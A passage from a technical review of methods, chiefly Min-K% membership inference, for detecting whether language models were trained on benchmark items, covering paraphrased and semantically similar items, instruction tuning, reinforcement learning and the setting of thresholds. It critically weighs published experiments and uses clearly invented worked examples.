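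The GSM8K result is encouraging for detecting leaked benchmarks, within limits. The test split resembles the training split so closely that leaked test problems would probably leave a similar trace if a developer repeated them as often and as late in training. A single copy early in pretraining is much harder to detect, as MMLU results from the Hubble models showed. The scored texts average about 209 tokens, so they almost certainly include the worked solutions as well as the questions, and an auditor can't assume that the developer trained on both. The AUCs near 1.0 come from comparing members with GSM8K problems that the team had checked against the training corpus. An auditor of a model with undisclosed data would have to find comparable unseen problems without being able to search the corpus to confirm that the model hadn't seen them.

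## Reworded and conceptually similar items

The GSM8K problems that Min-K% detected well were in the training data word for word. But a benchmark can also leak without being copied exactly, for example when a website rewords its questions or a developer generates similar training questions. Training on such text may raise the benchmark score while hardly changing the Min-K% score.

### Why rewording weakens the score

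Training on a text raises the probability of its tokens mainly in their original context. The probability also rises in similar contexts, since models generalise, but usually by less.

In the invented question about the baker ("A baker packs 6 rolls into each bag. She fills 14 bags and has 5 rolls left over. How many rolls did she bake?"), 14 comes after "She fills". The paraphrase begins "After filling 14 bags with 6 rolls apiece", which puts 14 before the 6. Training on the paraphrase makes 14 more likely after "After filling" but does little to raise its probability in the original question. The probability of the 5 should rise more, because in both versions the model has already processed a baker, 14 bags and 6 rolls before it reaches "has".

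The question about the gardener, who plants 8 bulbs in each of 11 rows and has 3 left, shares only common phrases with the original, such as "and has" and "How many". The tokens in these phrases are likely whether or not the model has seen the original, so they seldom count towards a Min-K% score.

These invented log-probabilities are for the five least likely tokens in the baker question, before and after different kinds of training. Every other token stays above −1.5.

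| Token | Before | After the exact question | After the paraphrase | After the gardener question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baker | −7.0 | −4.0 | −6.5 | −7.0 |
| packs | −6.5 | −3.5 | −6.5 | −6.3 |
| 14 | −4.5 | −2.0 | −4.1 | −4.5 |
| 6 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −3.8 | −4.0 |
| 5 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −2.1 | −3.0 |
| Min-20% score | −5.0 | −2.6 | −4.6 | −5.0 |

The benchmark score, however, depends on whether the model answers 89. A model trained on the paraphrase and its answer may have memorised that 14 bags of 6 rolls with 5 left over make 89, which would help just as much with the original wording. The gardener question has a different answer, 91, but training on it gives practice in the same method of multiplying and then adding.

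### Which texts count as the same

Fu and colleagues, who leave it to researchers to decide which texts count as the same item, write that choice as a function b(x, x′), equal to 1 if two texts count as the same and 0 if they don't. A model M with training data D has seen x if f(M, x) = 1, where

f(M, x) = 1 if b(x, x′) = 1 for at least one text x′ in D, and 0 otherwise

Even ordinary copies require some choice of b, because developers clean and filter their data, which produces slightly different versions of the same dataset. Fu and colleagues call contamination direct when the item itself is in the data, and indirect when the data contain a more distant variation, such as a machine paraphrase. Their experiments covered only direct contamination.

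The choice of b determines which of a detector's results are errors. When the training data contains only a paraphrase of an item, flagging the item is a false positive if only exact copies count, and not flagging it is a false negative if paraphrases count too.

An experiment with news articles shows how much can depend on this choice. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected articles that exist in several slightly different versions, as happens when many outlets publish the same report. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B repeatedly, with and without each article and its near-duplicates. They set a threshold that would flag 5% of articles when neither the article nor any near-duplicate was in the training data. When the data contained near-duplicates but not the article itself, Min-K% flagged 97% of the articles and Min-K%++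 flagged 82%. After they removed close duplicates from the data and retrained, the ordinary loss still flagged over 90% of articles whose remaining near-duplicates were less similar.

Liu and colleagues count these results as errors because they want to know whether one exact text was in the data, as a court might in a copyright dispute. In a benchmark audit, most of them would be correct detections, since a lightly edited copy of a question reveals the answer just as well as the original.

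An important exception is a copy with different numbers. Liu and colleagues measure similarity as the number of five-token sequences that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. They include near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.5 or more. Changing the 14 in the baker question to 15 would leave the two versions sharing 15 of 25 sequences, a similarity of 0.60, but would change the answer from 89 to 95. A high Min-K% score for the original might then come from a worksheet with the same story but a different answer. However, the news results may not apply to such short texts, because the changed number is one of the few unlikely tokens that the score depends on.

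A text becomes gradually harder to detect in training data as its copies become less exact. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, created 100 artificial sequences of 100 tokens and inserted ten versions of each, including the original, into books. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on these books and tested whether they could tell the originals from similar sequences outside the training data. With ten exact copies, the AUC was 0.90. It fell to 0.87 when the other nine copies each had 4 tokens replaced, and to 0.68 when they each had 32 replaced. The original on its own gave an AUC of 0.59, so even copies with about a third of their tokens replaced made it easier to detect.

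Shilov and colleagues divided the model's loss by that of a reference model, so their AUCs don't indicate how well Min-K% would do. They attribute the pattern to the fragments the copies share. *The mosaic memory of large language models*, which also tested paraphrases, concludes that this kind of memory is "syntactic rather than semantic", in that it depends more on shared tokens than on shared meaning.

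### Experiments with reworded text

An early result seems to contradict this account. When Shi and colleagues had ChatGPT reword the WikiMIA excerpts, Min-K%'s average AUC over five models fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. It fell from 0.76 to 0.74 for GPT-NeoX-20B and from 0.71 to 0.69 for OPT-66B, and did not change for LLaMA-65B.

The difference in dates between WikiMIA's members and non-members may explain this stability, since rewording an article does not change when its events took place. Perplexity was equally stable, and its average AUC fell by less than 0.01. A method that detected only the age of the subject would produce the same pattern. The test also reverses the situation in a benchmark audit. Shi and colleagues scored rewordings of texts the models had trained on, whereas an auditor scores the original question to find out whether the model trained on a rewording.

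*STAMP Your Content* (2025) avoids the problem with dates by comparing two rewordings of the same benchmark items. One set appeared once in a training corpus of 6.7 billion tokens, and the other stayed private. Min-K% did not distinguish the two sets, with AUCs of 0.50 on TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge and 0.48 on MMLU. Its AUCs were also only 0.44 to 0.48 when the set in the training corpus was compared with different, unseen items from the same benchmarks. Min-K% therefore failed to detect even the exact text in the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of rewording.

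Heavier training produces a weak signal, and rewording the training text weakens it further. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) reports Min-K% AUCs of 0.55 to 0.58 after fine-tuning on the exact text and 0.51 to 0.55 after fine-tuning on rewordings, with matched members and non-members in both cases.

Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, reports a far steeper decline. The paper compares detection methods on 450 items from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval in four scenarios. Its measure is the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged items that are contaminated) with recall R (the share of contaminated items that the method flags) as 2PR / (P + R). The results for Min-K% and for a search for shared 13-word sequences were:

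| What the training data contained | Min-K% | Search for shared sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Exact benchmark questions | 0.945 | 0.925 |
| Paraphrases | 0.610 | 0.400 |
| Conceptually similar items | 0.230 | 0.165 |
| Items with the same reasoning pattern | 0.250 | 0.210 |

The order is plausible, but the numbers are hard to trust. Mehta does not name the model whose probabilities Min-K% used or explain how that model was trained. The best competing method's F1 score on conceptually similar items is 0.550 in one table and 0.490 in another, where 0.490 appears for all three benchmarks. The reference list also credits the Min-K% paper to the wrong people.

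F1 scores also depend on the threshold and on the share of contaminated items, and Mehta gives neither. If half the items were contaminated, flagging every item would give an F1 score of 0.67, higher than Min-K% achieved on paraphrases. Part of the decline could come from a threshold that suited only exact copies.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) provide better evidence for the same order in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, although they used a different score. They trained Pythia-160m, a small pretrained model, for another 400 steps on general text mixed with items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They included four copies of each item and held back 200 other items. In separate runs, the copies were exact, paraphrased, shuffled into a different word order, or reduced to the answers. They repeated each run with five random seeds and, for each seed, also trained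 a matched model on clean text.

Their score was the average log-probability of all tokens, not Min-K%. For each contaminated model, they calculated the gap between the average scores of planted and held-out items, then subtracted the same gap in the clean model. This removes any difference in difficulty between the two groups. They express the result in "clean-model units", which presumably means standard deviations of the clean model's scores. If so, the formula AUC = Φ(d / √2) gives a rough idea of what the effects would mean for detection:

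| What the model trained on | Effect | Approximate AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | 1.01 ± 0.07 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Shuffled words | 0.44 ± 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Answers only | −0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.50 |

In the last row, answer-only training at first seemed to have an effect of 0.19, but the clean models showed a gap of the same size.

The paraphrases kept about 70% of the effect of the exact text, which is more than the baker example would suggest. One reason may be that the score was an average over all tokens, which picks up small gains on many of them, while Min-K% rises only if the least likely tokens do. The comparison between the kinds of exposure is also imperfect, because only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed the quality checks and the models therefore trained on unequal amounts of benchmark text. However, the kinds of exposure ranked in the same order for all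 five seeds.

Detecting an original from its paraphrase seems to depend heavily on how much the model trains on the paraphrase. Liu and colleagues also replaced their near-duplicate news articles with paraphrases that shared almost no five-token sequences with the originals. After the model trained on each paraphrase once, the ordinary loss flagged 10% of the originals at a threshold meant to flag 5%. But when they fine-tuned GPT-2 for several epochs on such paraphrases from another news dataset, the loss distinguished originals whose paraphrases were in the training data from other originals with an AUC of 0.89.

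A probability score might therefore detect that a developer has repeatedly fine-tuned a model on reworded benchmark questions. A single paraphrase in a pretraining corpus is much harder to detect, since Min-K% could barely detect a single exact copy in the Hubble models.

### Semantic duplicates in open training data

Missing reworded items is a bigger problem the more common they are and the more training on them affects the model. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, examined both questions with Olmo 3, whose training data is public. They searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for "semantic duplicates". A training example is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. This is a loose choice of b, since it includes more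 general problems with the same solution.

To find candidates, they converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. They then had a language model judge the closest matches. Every item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the items in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems.

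The MBPP result is not very surprising. One item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise that programmers have solved and published many times. The CodeForces figure is less certain. Spiesberger and colleagues call it a lower bound because they checked a limited number of matches and their judge missed some real duplicates. But false duplicates could also inflate the figure, since each item had 100 candidates. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of candidates, and its errors were independent, 63% of items would have at least one false duplicate. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many such errors.

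Standard filters would have removed very few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several developers' procedures, including GPT-3's search for shared 13-word sequences, and found that none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the pairs for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. A search that also matches similar words can find some of what these filters miss. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 benchmark items that only such a search flagged, and a manual check confirmed several as semantic contamination.

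To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or newly generated semantic duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on MBPP and on MuSR, a benchmark that tests reasoning about short stories:

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, copied half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, copied half | MBPP, other half |
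|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 68.6 | – | 48.8 |

Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR raised accuracy as much as fine-tuning on exact copies did. Accuracy rose about as much on the other half, although the fine-tuning data contained no copies or paraphrases of those questions, only different questions of the same kind. The gain on those questions came from conceptual similarity, so there was nothing for a membership test to detect. Texts that were only close in embedding made little difference, so sharing a general topic was not enough.

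Some of the gain may have come from the solutions instead of the questions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step answers used in fine-tuning, and gains were larger when a better model wrote them. Olmo 3 may have learned a good way to approach MuSR questions in general.

The effect also varied between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by almost 9 points. But ZebraLogic was a poor test case because Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data already contained about half of the benchmark's test set word for word. The developers have since corrected the error.

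Spiesberger and colleagues also tried to imitate realistic contamination. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given item, so they added four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions to a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten epochs, three models scored 13 to 17 points higher on those questions than models fine-tuned on clean data, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the benchmark.

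Calling this set-up "realistic" overstates its resemblance to ordinary training. The rate comes from simple programming exercises, and the search found no natural duplicates of MuSR. Every question in one half received duplicates at once, so the duplicates made up 5% of the fine-tuning data. Olmo 3 showed no difference on the other half after five epochs, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse. The two Qwen models showed a clear difference by the fifth epoch, so the effect seems real, although its size in ordinary training is unknown.

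Spiesberger and colleagues did not run Min-K% on these models, but they expect memorisation tests that rely on matching text to miss semantic duplicates.

Translation is an extreme form of rewording, since a translated question may share little more than numbers and names with the original. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on translated test sets and then tested it in English. Training on the French version of MathQA, a benchmark of mathematics problems, raised accuracy from 42% to 95%, close to the 98% reached by training on the English original. On MMLU, accuracy rose from 64% to as much as 81%.

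They did not test Min-K% either, but they measured how well the models could reproduce the English answer options in MMLU. Models trained on the English test set scored 73%, while those trained on a translation scored between 2% and 5%, below the clean model's 10%. These models had trained very heavily on a single benchmark, so the gains are probably larger than accidental leakage would produce.

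### Comparing accuracy on original and reworded questions

Auditors can also compare the model's accuracy on the original questions and on reworded versions. If the model memorised the original wording, it should do worse when the wording changes and the answer stays the same. This test requires only black-box access and measures how far correct answers depend on the benchmark's exact wording, which Min-K% doesn't measure.

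*MathConstruct* (2025) applied this check to a benchmark based on olympiad problems. Most models did about equally well on the original problems and on versions reworded by GPT-4o. The exception was OpenAI's o1-mini, whose two scores differed by 4.0 points, with a margin of error of 3.6. This gap was not significant after correcting for the number of models tested, since one of the 12 may well show a gap by chance.

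A larger drop would not prove contamination, because models can be sensitive to wording for other reasons. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 models on several paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points. Yet for up to 23% of questions, either the answer to the original wording or the most common answer across all versions was correct, but not both. The changes went in both directions, and memorising the original wording can't explain why a model would get only the paraphrases right.

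On GSM8K, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower when accuracy was averaged across the different wordings than on the original wording. Contamination might explain the drop, since GSM8K is old and widely copied, but so might faulty paraphrases. Human annotators judged 92 to 98% of the paraphrases they checked to be equivalent to the original, depending on the benchmark, so the share of faulty paraphrases may be about as large as the drop. Faghih and colleagues also tried stricter checks, which did not change their conclusions. On TruthfulQA, five models did better on average when the wording varied.

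Other comparisons are ambiguous in the same way. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) found lower accuracy on reworded school science questions, but it did not check for contamination, so its results cannot separate memorisation from sensitivity to wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that more models tended to do better on the original wording of older benchmarks, as expected if those benchmarks are more contaminated, but the correlation (−0.33) was not statistically significant.

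*SPENCE* (2026) ranks ten paraphrases of each question by how far their sentence structure is from the original, and tests whether accuracy falls as that distance grows. The questions ask a model to turn ordinary language into database queries. Accuracy fell considerably, which *SPENCE* treats as a possible sign of contamination. However, the most distant paraphrases may also be the hardest to understand. It would help to run the same test on similar questions written after the model's training, because an equal decline on those could not come from memorisation.

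The method works much better when the altered questions are no harder for clean models. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, using models that answer questions about images. They changed each image so that a different answer became correct, for example by altering the number on a speed-limit sign. On the MMStar benchmark, two clean models did 16 and 32 points better on the altered questions than on the originals. After training on the original test items, every version of these models did worse on the altered questions, by 7 to 43 points. Most audits have no clean models for comparison. Unlike simple rewording, changing the answer also makes memorisation a disadvantage.

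Comparing a model's scores on different wordings of a question is also a poor way to detect paraphrase contamination. A model that has learned the answer from a paraphrase may answer every version correctly, so its score would not drop. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest comparing the benchmark with another from the same field. A gain on only the first would suggest that the model had learned something specific to that benchmark. But a suitable second benchmark can be hard to find. For MuSR, they used a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so its lack of improvement on those stories is only weak evidence that its gains on MuSR were specific to MuSR.

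## Questions with answers, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

A benchmark question can also reach a model after pretraining, when developers mainly use instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. In instruction tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with written responses. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and an algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. Neither method has to train the model to predict the words of the question, which an auditor usually scores.

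### Training on the answer alone

The log-probability of a question x followed by its answer y has two parts:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

Pretraining on a benchmark item raises the probability of both the question and its answer. Instruction tuning often computes the loss only on the response, so it directly raises only the answer's probability. For the question about the baker's rolls, the model receives all 24 words as input, but only the tokens of "89", or of a written solution, count towards the loss. The question's probabilities may still change, because every prediction depends on the same weights, but training doesn't directly make "14" more likely after "She fills".

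Scoring the question and answer together may not help. With the answer added, the text has 25 tokens, and Min-20% averages the log-probabilities of the five least likely. In the invented figures used earlier, those five ranged from −7.0 to −3.0 and were all in the question. If training raised the answer token "89" from −2.5 to −0.1, the score would stay at −5.0.

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, tested Min-K% on this kind of contamination while developing a method of their own. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the answers to 1,000 biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge that came out after the model. Another 400 questions from the rest of WMDP served as untrained items. With k = 20, they flagged an item if the average probability of its least likely tokens was above 0.1. Their accuracy figures translate into these shares of flagged items:

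| Model | Text scored | Trained items flagged | Untrained items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | Whole item | 6% | 2% |
| After fine-tuning | Whole item | 2% | 3% |
| Before fine-tuning | Answer only | 0% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning | Answer only | 86% | 40% |

Min-K% missed nearly all the contamination when run on whole items. This was partly because of the threshold, since few ordinary texts have least likely tokens probable enough to pass it, and an AUC would have been a fairer test. Still, the method flagged fewer of the trained items after training than before.

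When applied to the answers alone, Min-K% detected most of the trained items but wrongly flagged 40% of the others. Zhang, Lin and Wan explain that the original model tended to reply at length, so a bare answer had a low probability. The fine-tuned model replied with a single letter and gave it a probability close to 1, whether or not it was correct. The correct letter therefore scored high whenever the model chose it, so Min-K% was in effect measuring whether the model answered correctly. A model that had learned the biology from a textbook would have scored just as high.

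The flags carry some information. A random trained item would outrank a random untrained one 73% of the time, counting ties as half. But an auditor could learn about as much without probabilities, by checking which questions the model gets right. Part of the gap may also come from the subject matter, because WMDP covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology. The choice of k makes no difference for a one-letter answer, since there is only one token to average.

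### Old questions with new solutions

Developers may also replace a benchmark's short answers with step-by-step solutions. Samuel and colleagues imitated this in 2024 by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-70B-chat for three epochs on benchmark questions with solutions that LLaMA-2-70B had written. They used different shares of each benchmark and left three test splits out entirely. These are their average Min-K% values, with k = 20:

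| Split | Share used in training | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU test | 100% | 7.40 | 5.46 | 1.94 |
| BIG-Bench-Hard | 100% | 8.40 | 4.47 | 3.93 |
| HumanEval test | 25% | 6.88 | 5.16 | 1.72 |
| ARC-Challenge train | 50% | 7.72 | 5.94 | 1.78 |
| ARC-Challenge test | 0% | 7.72 | 5.99 | 1.73 |
| DROP train | 50% | 6.04 | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| DROP test | 0% | 5.50 | 4.07 | 1.43 |
| GSM8K train | 25% | 7.87 | 6.12 | 1.75 |
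| GSM8K test | 0% | 7.88 | 6.23 | 1.65 |

The fall in Min-K% scores presumably means that the texts became more likely after training, as one would expect. Samuel and colleagues call it counterintuitive because scores should rise with exposure. But their figures are positive, and an average of log-probabilities cannot be above zero, so the sign is presumably reversed, as in the pseudocode that Shi, Ajith and colleagues published with the method.

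The untouched splits changed almost as much as the trained ones, so most of the change probably came from the model adapting to benchmark questions in general. The fall was 0.05 larger for the training split than for the test split on ARC-Challenge, 0.10 larger on GSM8K and 0.33 larger on DROP. Using only a quarter or half of a training split may have diluted the difference. BIG-Bench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell much further than the rest, but it had no untouched split for comparison. An auditor who compared the model before and after fine-tuning, without a control group, would have wrongly concluded that the developer had trained on all three untouched test splits.

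Instruction tuning is much easier to detect if the auditor has the exact response the model trained on. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the reference solutions to 64 competition problems, one epoch raised the AUC of Min-K% on those solutions from 0.492 to 0.683, and a second raised it to the 0.916 given earlier. Ordinary loss was nearly as effective, with AUCs of 0.661 and 0.908. An outsider could run this test on solutions published with a benchmark, but not on solutions a developer had generated privately.

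### Why reinforcement learning leaves so little to score

For mathematics and programming, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether each answer is correct. The model answers a question several times, and each attempt gets a reward r, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A common algorithm, GRPO, then computes an advantage for each attempt:

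A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model answers the baker question four times and gets 89 three times. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. The algorithm makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answer less likely. It never uses the question or the benchmark's own solution as text for the model to predict.

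This helps to explain why Min-K% detected nothing when Dai and colleagues used 64 benchmark problems in reinforcement learning. The training did have an effect. At least 59 of the 64 problems contributed to an update, and accuracy on all the training questions rose from 54.9% to 71.8%. But the loss on the reference solutions rose by 0.56 for both the members and the held-out problems, leaving a gap of less than 0.01 between the groups, compared with 0.16 after instruction tuning. The model had moved away from the style of the written solutions whether or not it had practised on the problem.

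### Min-K% on models trained by reinforcement

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, built RL-MIA, a benchmark for this problem. For each of two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, they added 15 of the 30 problems to a reinforcement-learning dataset and kept the other 15 as non-members. They also used two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Because this training changes a model's responses more than the probabilities it assigns to the question's tokens, they applied Min-K% to the responses. The average AUC was 0.49 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.42 for DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. When they trained a smaller Qwen model on one type of puzzle with three different algorithms, the AUC stayed between 0.46 and 0.54.

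Two later papers report odder results on models that developers had already released. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, compared 300 questions from each model's reinforcement-learning data with 300 from other problem sets. Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, compared 30 training questions per model with the 30 problems of AIME 2026. The first four rows below come from Zhang, Yue and colleagues' paper and the last three from *LaRA*:

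| Model | AUC, Min-K% | AUC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| JustRL-DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| SimpleRL-32B | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Eurus-2-7B-PRIME | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| LIMR | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The reported AUCs imply that Min-K% ranks seen questions below unseen ones on six of the seven models, but one of the scores may have the wrong sign. Perplexity and Min-K% usually rank texts in much the same order, so their AUCs should be close, yet in every row the two add up to about 1. Reversing the sign of one score, an easy mistake with this method, would produce this pattern. The four results that Tao and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also show it.

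Reversing the sign would raise the AUC of Min-K% to as much as 0.74 on the released models, but this would not be good evidence of detection either, since the seen and unseen questions come from different sources. Gwak and colleagues trained two of the models for two more epochs of reinforcement learning on data that included the 30 seen questions, and the AUC of Min-K% changed by no more than 0.01. If the score reflected exposure, the extra training should have changed it more. On RL-MIA, where the seen and unseen groups are more alike, reversing the sign would change the average AUCs from 0.49 and 0.42 to 0.51 and 0.58.

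Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, tried more thoroughly to adapt the method. They trained two Qwen models with two algorithms on some problems from the MATH test set and held back others. They then tested three Min-K% scores, which were the trained model's score on the reference answers, the difference between that score and the base model's, and the trained model's score on its own answers. The AUC was between 0.517 and 0.567 for all twelve combinations of model, algorithm and score.

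### Looking at how the model answers

Reinforcement learning does leave a trace in a model's answers, because the model tends to solve questions it has practised on in fewer ways. Zhang, Yue and colleagues counted three-word fragments of mathematical reasoning that recurred in at least half of the answers to a question. Between 50 and 200 training steps, the count rose from 856 to 4,673 for seen questions and from 840 to 3,476 for unseen ones. Answers to unseen questions also became more uniform, which limits how well any method based on this effect can work.

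Their detector, Min-kNN Distance, needs only generated text. It samples 32 answers to a question, counts the edits needed to turn each answer into the most similar other one, and divides that count by the answer's length. It then averages the ten smallest distances, and a low average suggests that the model trained on the question. The AUC was 0.66 to 0.76 on the four released models and 0.57 to 0.80 on four models they trained on logic puzzles.

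Tao and colleagues test for the same rigidity with Self-Critique, which prompts the model for a solution and then for a different one, and compares the model's uncertainty at each token in the two solutions. Similar patterns suggest that the model cannot depart from reasoning it learned in training. The average AUC on RL-MIA was 0.70 for the Qwen model and 0.64 for the DeepSeek one, though with only 15 problems in each AIME group, the standard error of a single result is about 0.1. The method may also be fragile. Tao and colleagues reported AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67 on the logic puzzles, but Self-Critique scored 0.43 to 0.54 when Zhang, Yue and colleagues trained the same two models on the same kinds of puzzle.

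An auditor who has the model from before reinforcement learning can do better. Liu, Zhang and colleagues propose DIBA, which has both versions of the model answer each question several times. It combines the change in accuracy with measures of how far the probabilities have shifted, with weights learned from labelled examples. Its AUC was 0.71 to 0.84. The conditions were favourable, since the labelled examples came from the same dataset and a full training run lasted 60 epochs.

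DIBA's success depended on what the model could already do. It reached 0.77 to 0.94 on questions where training had something to change, but only 0.49 to 0.55 on questions that the model always answered correctly before and after training. When every attempt gets the same reward, the formula makes every advantage zero, so the rewards for that question do not push the model in any direction. This weakness matters less for a benchmark audit, because practising on a question that the model already gets right every time cannot raise its score.

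### Which text, which format and which model

The auditor has to match the score to the kind of exposure in question:

| How the model met the item | What training made more likely | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The question, and the answer if it was there | Min-K% of the question |
| Instruction tuning, loss on the whole item | The question and the response | Min-K% of either |
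| Instruction tuning, loss on the response | The response, given the question | Min-K% of the exact response |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own successful answers | Variety and accuracy of new answers |

Scoring the response means feeding the model the question first but averaging only over the response's tokens. This works best for long written solutions. The score of a short answer mostly reflects whether the model knows the answer, and a newly generated solution may share little wording with the one in the training data.

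The prompt format can change a score as much as exposure does. Suppose a chat model gives answer B a probability of 90% but begins only 1% of its replies with a bare letter. "B" then has a probability of 0.9% as the first token, and a log-probability of −4.7. Training the model to reply with single letters, even on unrelated questions, could raise the probability to 90% and the log-probability to −0.1. To look for instruction-tuning exposure, the auditor should place the question in the user's turn of a conversation, with the model's standard chat markers, and score the reply. Plain text is a closer match for pretraining data. In either case, the suspect items and the comparison items must have the same format.

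If the developer has released the base model, it is the better choice for detecting pretraining exposure, because post-training has not altered its probabilities. The base model may still have trained on questions with answers, as OLMo 2 did with GSM8K during mid-training. Exposure during post-training can show up only in the post-trained model. Subtracting the base model's score from the post-trained model's removes some of the differences in how predictable the items are, but the results from Samuel and colleagues show that the auditor would also need comparable items that the model has certainly not seen.

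An outside auditor seldom knows at which training stage an item might have leaked. Trying every combination of text, format and model until one looks suspicious would produce more false alarms, so the auditor should decide which combinations to test before computing any scores.

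## From item scores to a verdict on a benchmark

Once the auditor has chosen a text, a format and a model, they score every item in the benchmark and must then turn the scores into a decision. Shi and colleagues mostly avoided this step by reporting AUCs. Zhang, Lin and Wan point out that no single threshold will suit every audit, because the distribution of scores varies across models and datasets.

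### The threshold in the GPT-3 book audit

Shi and colleagues set a threshold to test whether GPT-3 had trained on copyrighted books from Books3, a collection in the Pile. They used 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised (members) and 50 books first published in 2023 (non-members). They took 100 excerpts of 512 words from each book and chose the threshold that classified the most excerpts correctly. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.88 on these 10,000 excerpts, compared with 0.84 for perplexity.

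Shi and colleagues then applied the threshold to another 10,000 excerpts, 100 from each of 100 books in Books3. In nearly 90% of the books, it flagged more than half of the excerpts, and in several it flagged all of them. They call this strong evidence that GPT-3 trained on books from Books3.

The weak point is the choice of non-members, which all date from 2023, while the books in Books3 are older. The audit had no older books that GPT-3 hadn't seen, so it can't show how many excerpts from such books the threshold would have flagged. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) ran a comparable check on Wikipedia. It kept WikiMIA's recent articles as non-members but replaced the members with articles from the Pile's held-out data, so the Pythia models had trained on neither group. Min-K% still separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.7.

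The book result may still be right. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.88 means that the threshold flagged about 20% of the 2023 excerpts, far below the rates for most Books3 books. The members were also an unusually well-memorised set, which should have raised the threshold. But the audit can't separate the effect of training from the effect of age. The 100 excerpts from each book also aren't independent evidence, because they share an author, a subject and a date. If one scores high for reasons unrelated to training, the others probably will too.

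### A threshold for generated code

Outside readers may learn little about the reference used to set a threshold, as a study of generated code shows. In *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*, Baggio, Lunardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether six language models solve more competitive programming problems when the prompt includes similar solved ones. To check whether the models were reproducing remembered code, they applied Min-K% to the best solution to each of 81 problems. Because most lines had a "membership confidence" above 0.5, they concluded that the models had probably seen much of this code, or something close to it, in pretraining.

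Their threshold is the average of the 75th percentile of the scores of known members and the 25th percentile of the scores of non-members. They don't identify the texts in either group, so nobody can work out the threshold's false-positive rate. For closed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it is hard to see which programs an outsider could count as known members.

The direction of the test is also unclear. The score is an average of log-probabilities, yet the published algorithm labels high-scoring texts as non-members, the reverse of the original rule. Those labels are correct only if the program used negative log-probabilities. It may have, because the percentile formula makes sense only if members score lower than non-members.

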